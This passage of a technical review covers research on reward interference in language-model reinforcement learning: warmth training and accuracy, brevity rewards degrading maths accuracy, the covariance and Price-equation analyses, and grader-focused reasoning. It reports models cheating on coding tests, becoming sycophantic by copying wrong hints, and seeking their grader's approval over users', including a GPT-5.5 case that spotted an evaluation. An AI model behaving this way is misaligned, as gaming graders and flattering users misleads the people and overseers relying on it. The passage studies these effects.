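Word filters have a different weakness in that developers must know which words to look for. A filter for "goblin" would miss mentions of pigeons, and one that removed every example mentioning frogs would delete many legitimate ones. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing model behavior, which may help them find the next tic sooner. Its account doesn't report how often a model trained after the fixes mentions these creatures. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed evidence up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models from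 any developer.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to contain a habit without listing words. During training under one prompt, they added a penalty for changing how the model behaves with no system prompt:

loss = reinforcement learning loss under the training prompt + w · KL(new model ‖ original model, both with no system prompt)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and w sets the strength of the penalty. In the programming experiment, with w = 0.05, the penalty cut cheating to 0.2% under the programmer prompt and to zero under the other three. Final accuracy was still about 2 to 6 percentage points above the untrained model's. A more common penalty, which discourages changes under the training prompt itself, also eliminated cheating but removed most of the gain in accuracy.

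A version of this method for supervised fine-tuning also worked for goblin mentions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced average mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%. A developer who wanted to keep a personality nerdy without affecting other conversations would want this result. The models in these tests had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each run had a single target behavior, so the method still needs testing in a large run with many rewards.

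### Whether persona training affects accuracy

Mentioning a goblin out of place rarely makes an answer wrong, but other personality traits could do more damage if they affect which facts a model states. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They used supervised fine-tuning without rewards, so their study is an analogy for personality rewards, not an example of rewards interfering in one run.

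The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and requests to promote conspiracy theories.

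*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on April 29, 2026, the same day OpenAI explained the goblins. This version reports that warmth training increased error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The increase was larger when users expressed feelings or mistaken beliefs.

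| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.43 for plain questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to check whether warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B dropped 8.6 points on one knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length, errors were still 6.99 points higher.

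The most informative control trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The 2025 version did this with two models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, and were consistently lower than the warm models' rates. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. For example, cold answers are also more direct, which might itself improve accuracy.

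Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disputed the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and added a control that the original study lacked, in which they trained on the same conversations with unaltered responses. They tested three models of about 8 billion parameters each, using the same four sets of questions as the original study. The table averages their results over the three models for three of these sets, two of which they presented as multiple choice.

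| Test | Change after training on unaltered responses | Change after training on warm responses |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

On these tests, training on unaltered responses did about as much harm as training on warm ones. The fourth test was MASK, the source of the conspiracy-theory requests, which Shi and colleagues scored for whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Both kinds of training raised one model's score by more than 30 points and lowered the other two models' scores, with unaltered responses causing the larger losses. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. This objection is serious for small models but weaker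 for large ones, because the cold controls in the earlier study used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and those models kept their accuracy. Llama-8B was the only model trained in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran no cold control for it.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone still matters for honesty. They trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each subject. Warm training now had little effect on general knowledge, but all three warm models became less honest on MASK, by 9 to 23 points. They also scored 7 to 29 points below the models trained with a tone suited to each subject.

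The *Nature* version of the warmth study suggests rewarding warmth and accuracy together as a possible remedy. Shi and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with joint rewards, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 emotional messages. An AI judge scored each response for empathy. The total reward also included a second score for general quality, including accuracy, which counted half as much, and a penalty for responses longer than 768 tokens. The judge had no reference answers, so it could not reliably detect factual errors.

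After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on counseling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics score stayed at 87%, and its medical knowledge score rose from 61% to 63%. None of the training prompts were trivia questions, so the drop in general knowledge accuracy may be another case of transfer across prompts.

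The evidence from this run is thin. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so a 6-point drop is seven or eight answers and could easily be noise. The drop in general knowledge, measured on 500 questions, is more substantial. But the researchers trained only once and did not repeat the run without the empathy reward, so their objection to the warmth study also applies here. Training on emotional messages might have reduced the model's factual recall regardless of the reward.

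## Accuracy, brevity and clarity rewarded together

Lu and Jiang trained small language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity together. They also trained one of the models on each reward alone, a kind of control missing from Shi and colleagues' joint-reward experiment, which used different rewards. All three of Lu and Jiang's rewards score the same response, so they can interfere through both combined scoring and selection among responses.

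### The rewards and the ways of combining them

The model was trained on 300 problems and tested on 100 from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with known answers. At each training step, it wrote 16 responses to each of 32 problems, and three rules each scored every response 0 or 1. The rules come from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

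| Reward | A response scores 1 if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | its last boxed answer matches the reference answer |
| Clarity | it has a boxed answer and either two list items or two sequence words, such as "first" and "then" |
| Brevity | it is shorter than the average of all responses so far in training |

The clarity reward depends only on whether a response has the outward form of step-by-step reasoning, so a wrong solution can earn it. The brevity threshold moves with the average response length, so as responses get shorter, a length that earned the reward early in training may not earn it later.

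The simplest method Lu and Jiang tested is a weighted sum with fixed weights of 0.333, 0.333 and 0.334. They also tested eight more elaborate methods. Dynamic shifts weight during training toward objectives whose gradients indicate the most overall improvement. A Lagrangian method maximizes accuracy and raises the weight on brevity or clarity whenever its average is below 0.9. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization moves weight toward the objectives furthest below the best value seen so far. PAMA finds its weights by solving an optimization problem over the rewards. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, come from research on training one network for several tasks, and use each objective's gradient or loss. For instance, MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which points in a direction that improves every objective if one exists.

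Most runs used REINFORCE++, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The researchers ran it without clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They repeated the MATH-500 experiments using GRPO with clipping.

### Which models lost accuracy

Under fixed weights, the accuracy of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose from 2% to about 50% within the first 40 steps, then fell to 36%. Over the whole run, clarity rose from 3% to 99% and responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. The instruction-tuned version of the model started at 48% accuracy. Under every method except PAMA, which barely changed the model, its accuracy peaked at 53% to 58% and ended below its starting point, at 38% to 46%.

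Qwen3-1.7B-Base did better. With fixed weights, it still fell 20 points from its peak as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens, but seven of the eight other methods improved all three measures. The exception was again PAMA, which failed to learn the task.

Lu and Jiang count a run as interference if one objective improves while another falls from its peak by more than 15% of its observed range and by more than the measurement noise. Across ten methods, including their own remedy, 19 of the 30 runs on these three models qualified, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs qualified, all but one on the Qwen2.5 models.

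Accuracy might have fallen because reinforcement learning is unstable even with a single reward. The control runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base tested this explanation. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Rewards in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
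| Brevity only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, fixed weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

The model trained on accuracy alone lost 5.9 points from its peak, while the model trained on all three rewards lost 14.1, so instability explains less than half of the larger drop. The model trained on brevity alone learned to write two-token responses, which are too short to contain a solution.

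The joint run succeeded in raising the total reward it was trained on. The average of the three rewards rose from 0.35 to 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the accuracy-only model. Brevity is 1 before training because there is no earlier average length to compare with, and each later score uses that run's own average. The accuracy-only model would have scored even lower if its responses had been compared with the joint run's much shorter ones. Some of the lost accuracy results from weighting the three rewards equally, since a short, clear but wrong answer still earns two-thirds of the maximum.

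The brevity reward is the most likely cause. When Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model to write code, rewarding only passing tests and brevity, its pass rate fell from 57% to 42% as its programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. They did not train with the accuracy and clarity rewards alone, which would have shown whether brevity was the cause in mathematics.

Larger models showed the same split. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, from 74% to 51% for Ministral-8B and from 50% to 38% for Llama-3.1-8B, and responses shortened to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on both sets of problems it was trained on, from 31% to 80% and from 49% to 95%, and its responses shortened only from about 1,900 tokens to about 650. Lu and colleagues had earlier trained Qwen3-8B with the same rewards and fixed weights, and reported accuracies between 78% and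 84% across three choices of weights and three algorithms. Those figures average over each run's best checkpoints, so they could hide a decline late in training.

### The covariance rule

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for how one update changes each objective. Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives response y, and s(y) the total score of that response. An idealized update applies the formula from the flattery example to one small step, multiplying each probability by the exponential of the score:

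p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(η · s(y)) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z is the current average of exp(η · s(y)), which keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

When η is small, exp(η · s) is approximately 1 + η · s, and Z is approximately 1 + η · s̄, where s̄ is the average score. Dividing one by the other gives:

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η · (s(y) − s̄)]

Responses with above-average totals therefore become more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. To see what this does to one reward r, such as accuracy, multiply both sides by r(y) and add up over all responses. The change in the average of r is then:

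η · [average of (r · s) − (average of r) · (average of s)] = η · Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive when responses with a high r also tend to have a high total. So accuracy rises if correct responses have above-average totals, and falls if their totals are below average. Averaging the covariance over prompts gives the predicted change for the training set.

The rule also shows how the total reward can keep rising while accuracy falls. To first order, the total cannot fall, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. A component such as accuracy can still have a negative covariance with the total, in which case it falls.

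If the total is a weighted sum of three rewards, the covariance for the first one splits into three terms:

Cov(r₁, s) = w₁ · Var(r₁) + w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂) + w₃ · Cov(r₁, r₃)

Combined scoring has its effect through the weights in this formula. Selection among responses works through the covariances, which depend on what the model's high-scoring responses have in common.

The weights can determine whether accuracy rises or falls. In an invented example, half of a model's responses are correct, so accuracy has a variance of 0.25. The correct responses tend to be long and loosely formatted, so accuracy has a covariance of −0.15 with brevity and −0.12 with clarity. With equal weights, the covariance of accuracy with the combined reward is proportional to 0.25 − 0.15 − 0.12 = −0.02, and accuracy falls. With weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 0.25 on each of the others, the covariance is 0.125 − 0.0375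 − 0.03 = +0.0575, and accuracy rises. The break-even weight on accuracy is about 0.35, slightly above the equal weight of 0.33.

GRPO differs from the idealized update in two ways. First, it divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which changes the size of the update but not its sign. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) show in *CorrGRPO* that this standard deviation is larger when rewards are positively correlated. Second, GRPO clips some token updates. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if the amount clipping removes from the update is smaller than the improvement expected without clipping.

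### How an objective can start to fall

The covariances depend on the responses the model currently writes, so they change as the model changes. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base wrote an average of 989 tokens against a limit of 1,024, so many of its responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer. At that stage, shorter responses may well be more likely to be correct, in which case rewarding brevity helps accuracy. Once every response reaches an answer, the shortest ones may be those that skip necessary steps, in which case the same reward lowers accuracy. A reward that the model learns easily can also dominate the total before a harder one has improved much.

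Two objectives can interfere in this way even if a single response could satisfy both. Suppose a model writes only two kinds of response to a problem. The first is correct but long and untidy, and scores 1/3 in total. The second is wrong but short and tidy, and scores 2/3. Each update adds η/3 to the log-odds of the wrong response. If the model starts at 50% accuracy and η is 0.1, accuracy falls to 12% after 60 steps.

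A short, tidy and correct response would score 1, more than either of the others. But the update only multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with a probability near zero stays near zero. The objectives therefore conflict only within the narrow range of responses the model produces.

### How well the rule fits the experiments

The rule tracks improvement well in some runs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 8% to 90% over the first 35 steps and then leveled off. Its covariance with the total reward averaged 0.057 during the rise and 0.009 afterward.

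The rule does much worse at explaining the declines. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 14 points from its peak, even though fewer than 1% of training prompts had a negative covariance for any of the rewards. In the coding run, the pass rate also fell despite its positive average covariance. In a summarization experiment, coverage of the reference summary dropped from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank to about four tokens, although its average covariance was also positive.

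Negative covariance best matched a decline on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The "helpfulness" reward there counted words, up to 150, so it directly opposed brevity. The helpfulness reward's covariance was negative on 42% of prompts, and the reward ended 0.04 lower than it started, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across runs. The average covariance, which the rule uses, was still slightly positive.

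Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the rule covering only a single small step. There are at least two other possible explanations. First, the derivation assumes that the model can change its answers to one problem without affecting the rest, but real updates transfer across prompts. Second, the covariances come from training problems, while the accuracy figures come from test problems. The control runs went through the 300 training problems more than 30 times, so the model may have learned those answers well enough to state them briefly, which would not help with new problems. Accuracy on the training problems would show whether this happened, but the researchers report only test results.

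Gradient conflict does not explain the declines either. The similarity between the objectives' gradients was mostly zero or slightly positive throughout training. However, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) points out that, in training on several domains, nearly perpendicular gradients do not rule out interference.

### Adjusting the weights during training

The rule suggests monitoring each objective's covariance and giving the objective more weight when its covariance gets too low. Lu and Jiang first called their version of this remedy Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA) and renamed it COVER in a later revision without changing the formulas.

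After each update, the method measures how strongly training reinforced each response. This is the response's advantage multiplied by the ratio of its tokens' new probabilities to their old ones, leaving out any tokens whose updates were clipped. For each reward m, it computes the covariance between this quantity and the reward across the 16 responses to a prompt, then averages over the batch to get cₘ. One batch gives a noisy estimate, so the method keeps a moving average c̄ₘ, in which each new value counts for a tenth. It compares this average with a target cₘ* that the developer has chosen:

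deficit δₘ = max(0, cₘ* − c̄ₘ)

new weight = old weight · exp(0.05 · δₘ)

If the target is 0.40 and the moving average is 0.10, the deficit is 0.30 and the weight grows by about 1.5% in that step. If the average is above the target, the weight stays the same. The method never lowers a weight, but raising one reduces the others' share of the total. The method doesn't need a separate gradient for each objective, so it adds almost no computation to training.

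The choice of target turned out to matter a great deal. These are averages over three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Brevity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
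| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The target of 0.15, the setting listed for CTWA, did no better than fixed weights. The highest target raised accuracy by about eight problems out of 100 and closed a little under half of the gap to accuracy-only training, but it made responses less brief.

The moving average usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more. The method therefore raised the accuracy weight at every step, whether or not accuracy needed more weight. At these settings it works much like a schedule that steadily raises the accuracy weight, and a simple schedule or a larger fixed weight might do as well. Lu and Jiang made such a comparison only on IFEval, where holding the weights at their averages from the adaptive run gave lower instruction-following scores than adapting them (0.676 against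 0.714) but higher helpfulness scores (0.764 against 0.729).

Results in other experiments were mixed. In a single run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the method cut the fall in accuracy from 20 points to 4 and reached 65%, the best final accuracy of any method. In the coding experiment, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14 points to 9, while brevity dropped from 0.86 to 0.72. With GRPO, it only matched fixed weights on all three small models. It also failed to preserve coverage in the summarization experiment. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while the method raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%.

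The best target also changed with model size. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 cut the fall over the first 210 steps from 36 points to 19. The 0.40 target that worked best on the smaller model increased the fall to 49 points, and results varied greatly between runs. A developer would therefore have to search for a target for each model, and might gain as much by searching over fixed weights instead.

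Nearly all of these experiments used rewards computed by rules, which always give the same response the same score. Reward models and AI judges make errors, and if two of them share a bias, such as favoring long answers, their scores will covary for reasons unrelated to quality. A method that uses covariances would then respond to the bias too.

### Why some models kept their accuracy

The covariance rule describes a single training step from a model's current state, so it cannot explain why the same rewards hurt Qwen2.5 but mostly did not hurt Qwen3. Lu and Jiang's second explanation is based on the shape of the objective, which is how the average total reward varies with the network's weights. Training follows the slope upward. If the slope flattens where the model writes short, tidy, wrong answers, training can stall there, even though much better policies exist.

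The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a standard tool in optimization theory, rules out such plateaus:

½ · ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

V is the average total for a prompt, V* is the best achievable value, and ∇V is the gradient, whose length measures the steepness of the slope. If μ is positive, the slope can be flat only where the total is already at its best. Lu and Jiang derive a value of μ that satisfies the inequality:

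μ = (1/2B) · [p*/(1 − p*) · s* · γ − 2B · σ_max]

Here p* is the probability the model already assigns to the best response, s* is that response's score, and B is the largest possible score. The factor γ is larger when the tokens of the best response push the network's weights in similar directions. The last term, which contains σ_max, allows for the worst-case effect of all the other responses on the update.

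A model learns all the objectives more easily if it already writes good responses fairly often and if learning one part of such a response helps with the rest. Raising p* from 1% to 20% makes the first term about 25 times as large. Two models with different tendencies from pretraining can therefore react differently to identical rewards.

The account has a serious gap as a proof. It assumes that no token's probability exceeds 1 − ε before training reaches the optimum, so a response of L tokens has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^L, and p*/(1 − p*) is at most 1/(Lε). By its formula, γ is at most about √L · ε · σ_min, where σ_min is no larger than σ_max. The first term in the brackets is then at most about B · σ_min/√L, which is smaller than the 2B · σ_max subtracted from it. μ is therefore negative under the theorem's own assumptions, so the theorem rules out nothing.

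Lu and Jiang did not calculate these quantities for Qwen2.5 or Qwen3, because doing so takes too much compute for modern language models. They also tried a training method that pushed the tokens' gradients into closer agreement, but it did not produce the gains they hoped for.

Qwen2.5 lost accuracy at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while Qwen3 gained at 8 billion and, under most methods, at 1.7 billion, so the difference between the families is more likely due to pretraining than to size. Response length may also play a part. Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens at the end of training, enough to work through a problem, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base lost accuracy under fixed weights as its responses shrank to about 210. Training both families with the same minimum response length would show whether Qwen2.5 still loses accuracy when its responses are long enough for reasoning.

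## Traits that spread although no reward names them

The covariance rule in the previous section describes how one update changes a reward, but it works for any property of a model's responses, including those that no reward measures. Soubki and colleagues applied it to such traits and arrived at the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe how a population changes under natural selection. They compare the spread of unrewarded traits to an experiment that began in 1959, in which the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

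### The Price equation

Give each response y to a prompt x a trait score s(x, y), such as 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average score over the responses the model writes:

T = E[s]

An update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω:

ω = new probability / old probability

The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average of ω over the old model's responses is 1. To find an average for the new model, one can take the old model's responses and weight each by its ω. If the update also changes a response's score by Δs, the new trait level is E[ω(s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old level gives:

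ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

Because E[ω] = 1, the first two terms equal E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the update raises the probability of responses that have the trait. Suppose 30% of a model's responses flatter the user, and an update makes each of them 20% more likely. The selection term is then 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.06, so the share of flattering responses rises to 36%.

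The second term, transmission, covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero whenever the score depends only on the prompt and the response, because a reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when the score depends on the model's internal activations, since an update may change the activations that the same text produces.

A hitchhiker trait is one that the reward does not target but whose selection terms have a nonzero sum over a period of training.

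### A trait with no effect on the reward

The first experiment replaced the language model with a table of probabilities. The table had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, and every action started out equally likely. Each action had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned the reward. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward.

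The table was trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates at each of several correlations between the trait and quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward was identical in every case. Training could not create the trait if no action had it to begin with.

This example isolates selection among responses. Each prompt had its own row of probabilities, and updating one row did not change the others, so transfer across prompts could not have contributed.

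### Sycophancy from a reward for correct arithmetic

The second experiment trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, with four answer options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint, for example that another person had suggested option D. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer agreed with the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses per question.

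To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues used 512 other questions and showed the model each one twice, with a different wrong hint each time. A question's score is how often the model chose the first wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other one. If the model picks option B in 40% of responses when the hint is B, and in 10% when the hint is C, the question scores 0.3. The subtraction removes mistakes the model would make anyway. The average score is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

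| How often training hints were correct | Average reward for always copying the hint | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | – | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |

Sycophancy appeared only when hints were correct more than a quarter of the time. Above that rate, copying the hint earns more than guessing at random among four options, which earns 0.25 on average.

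Copying was still a worse strategy than doing the arithmetic. The model trained without hints answered 99% of the test questions correctly when they came without a hint. Some runs may never have reached that accuracy because of how GRPO computes advantages. Once a model copies every hint, all eight responses to a question give the same answer and earn the same reward, so the update has nothing to reinforce. A model that reaches this point early can keep copying even if half its answers are wrong.

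The sycophancy in this experiment differs from the trait in the table because copying a correct hint earns the reward, while the table's trait had no influence on it. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for accuracy can teach a model to rely on the user, which is closer to learning a shortcut than to acquiring an unrelated by-product. Both traits still meet the definition of a hitchhiker trait because the reward did not depend on agreement itself.

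The model never trained on the test prompts, and their hints were always wrong, so following them would have earned no reward. Training on other prompts still made the model more likely to follow these hints. The equation's selection term includes this increase because the factor ω covers every change in a response's probability. In this report's terms, the selection term combines selection among responses with transfer across prompts.

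### Features inside the model

The third experiment followed traits inside a model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Soubki and colleagues applied one with 32,768 features to one layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and scored each response on each feature by the feature's highest activation at any token. They trained the model on GSM8K word problems, rewarding only correct answers, and changed only the layers after the measured one. A given response therefore always produced the same scores, which kept the transmission term at zero.

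Before training, the researchers measured how strongly each feature correlated with correct answers and chose 15 to follow. Five had correlations of about 0.26, five had correlations between −0.37 and −0.40, and five had almost no correlation. Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. The other five stayed near their starting levels overall.

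Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving after that. A feature's initial correlation with the reward predicted the direction of its change better than the size.

### From accounting to prediction

The Price equation's estimates closely matched the measurements in all three experiments. In the arithmetic experiment, the estimated and measured changes in sycophancy, averaged over the three runs in each condition, differed by less than 0.016 at the end of training. For the internal features, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

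These matches provide little evidence about why the traits spread. When the trait score is fixed, E[ωs] is by definition the new trait level, so the covariance must equal the change, even if the update altered the weights at random. Any mismatch comes from estimating the averages with a limited number of samples. In the table experiment, the final error was at most 0.005 with 64 or more samples per update, but reached 0.024 with fewer. Comparisons between conditions, such as the different hint accuracies, provide the evidence that the reward caused the changes.

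Soubki and colleagues use the equation to account for changes and do not claim it can forecast them. Calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update, when the trait has already changed. To predict the change, a developer would have to estimate ω from the rewards, as the covariance rule does for a single small step, and allow for transfer from other prompts. Predicting a whole run also requires knowing how the covariance will change as the model learns.

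For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance with the reward has a simple form:

Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Here p is the share of responses with the trait, a is their average reward, and b is the average reward of the others. If the trait appears in 10% of responses, and responses with it succeed 70% of the time against 50% for the rest, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. If the model later learns to succeed 70% of the time without the trait, the covariance falls to zero and the trait stops spreading. A forecast therefore needs to include how quickly the model improves with and without the trait.

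Soubki and colleagues suggest penalizing an unwanted trait by subtracting λs from the reward. As with the penalty on flattery in the GPT-4o example, the trait stops growing when λ cancels its reward advantage, a − b, which is 0.2 here. This advantage changes during training, so the λ needed to cancel it also changes.

In the arithmetic experiment, runs with the same hint accuracy and reward rule ended very differently, so some forecasts may have to be probabilistic.

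The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses two factors to predict which patterns of reasoning will emerge from training. These are how much a pattern leads to behavior that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. This approach resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes a prior probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework developed by Teun van der Weij and coauthors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The Price equation combines everything that changes a response's probability into a single factor, ω. Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. It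 also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as trying to please whatever grades the response. An environment is a type of task together with its way of scoring responses, so this prediction matters for runs with many rewards.

### Why variety might favor general strategies

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explains the intuition with a mathematical toy model, which divides a model's responses into those that reason about how to get a high reward and those that use task-specific skills. Either approach can eventually solve every task. Reasoning about reward can win in a single environment if it improves faster than the task-specific skill, or if it works better at the start and the skill improves slowly.

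Adding environments favors whichever approach transfers better between them. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 0.1% of responses, and these responses initially succeed more often than the rest. The first update in an environment adds 0.04 to the log-odds of such reasoning. Each later update in that environment adds 2% less than the one before, because the task-specific skill is catching up. The reasoning habit transfers fully to other environments, but the task-specific skills don't transfer at all. The run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments.

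| Environments | Updates in each | Total added to log-odds | Responses that reason about the grader after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 500 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 333 | 6.0 | 29% |
| 5 | 200 | 9.8 | 95% |

In a single environment, the task-specific skill catches up before the habit has spread far. Each additional environment starts with the full gap in success, which reinforces the habit again. The result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. If task-specific skills also carried over completely, the gap would close everywhere at once, and the final share would be 0.7% regardless of the number of environments.

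The essay's simulations produced a similar pattern under less extreme assumptions. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning was at the start, the more environments it took for that reasoning to dominate. This held even when environments differed, provided that reasoning about reward was more successful on average and carried over at least as well as direct skills.

*Physics of RL* contains no experiments on language models, and it acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in one way never helps the model do it in the other way. A reader commented that arithmetic also generalizes well. Varied training should therefore strengthen many broadly useful skills that developers want. Whether it also makes a model focus on its grader depends on which patterns give the larger advantage.

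### Pleasing the grader

Most traits help with some rewards and hurt with others. Brevity avoids a length penalty but can reduce accuracy, and in the goblin incident the personality reward was unusual among the signals in favoring creatures. Working out what the grader rewards could help with every reward, because a grader computes each one. This trait's covariances with the separate rewards would then tend to have the same sign and add up in the weighted sum.

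*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The paper measures this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

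The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents described which coding style the grader scored highly, but not how AI models behaved. The researchers chose this method over describing the grader's preferences in the prompt because models are sometimes suspicious of such claims. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between graders and users as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style.

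Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain style, it might adopt that style because it infers that users want it too. The documents therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences swapped. For a style f, such as double quotation marks, the measure is:

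gap = logit(rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority does not) − logit(rate of f when the preferences are swapped)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. If a model uses double quotes in 80% of programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 1.39 − (−0.85) ≈ 2.2. A positive gap means the model followed the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favored the authority it was trained to please. On three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The model had leaned toward the grader before this training, so the measure tracks changes better than it identifies a model's top priority.

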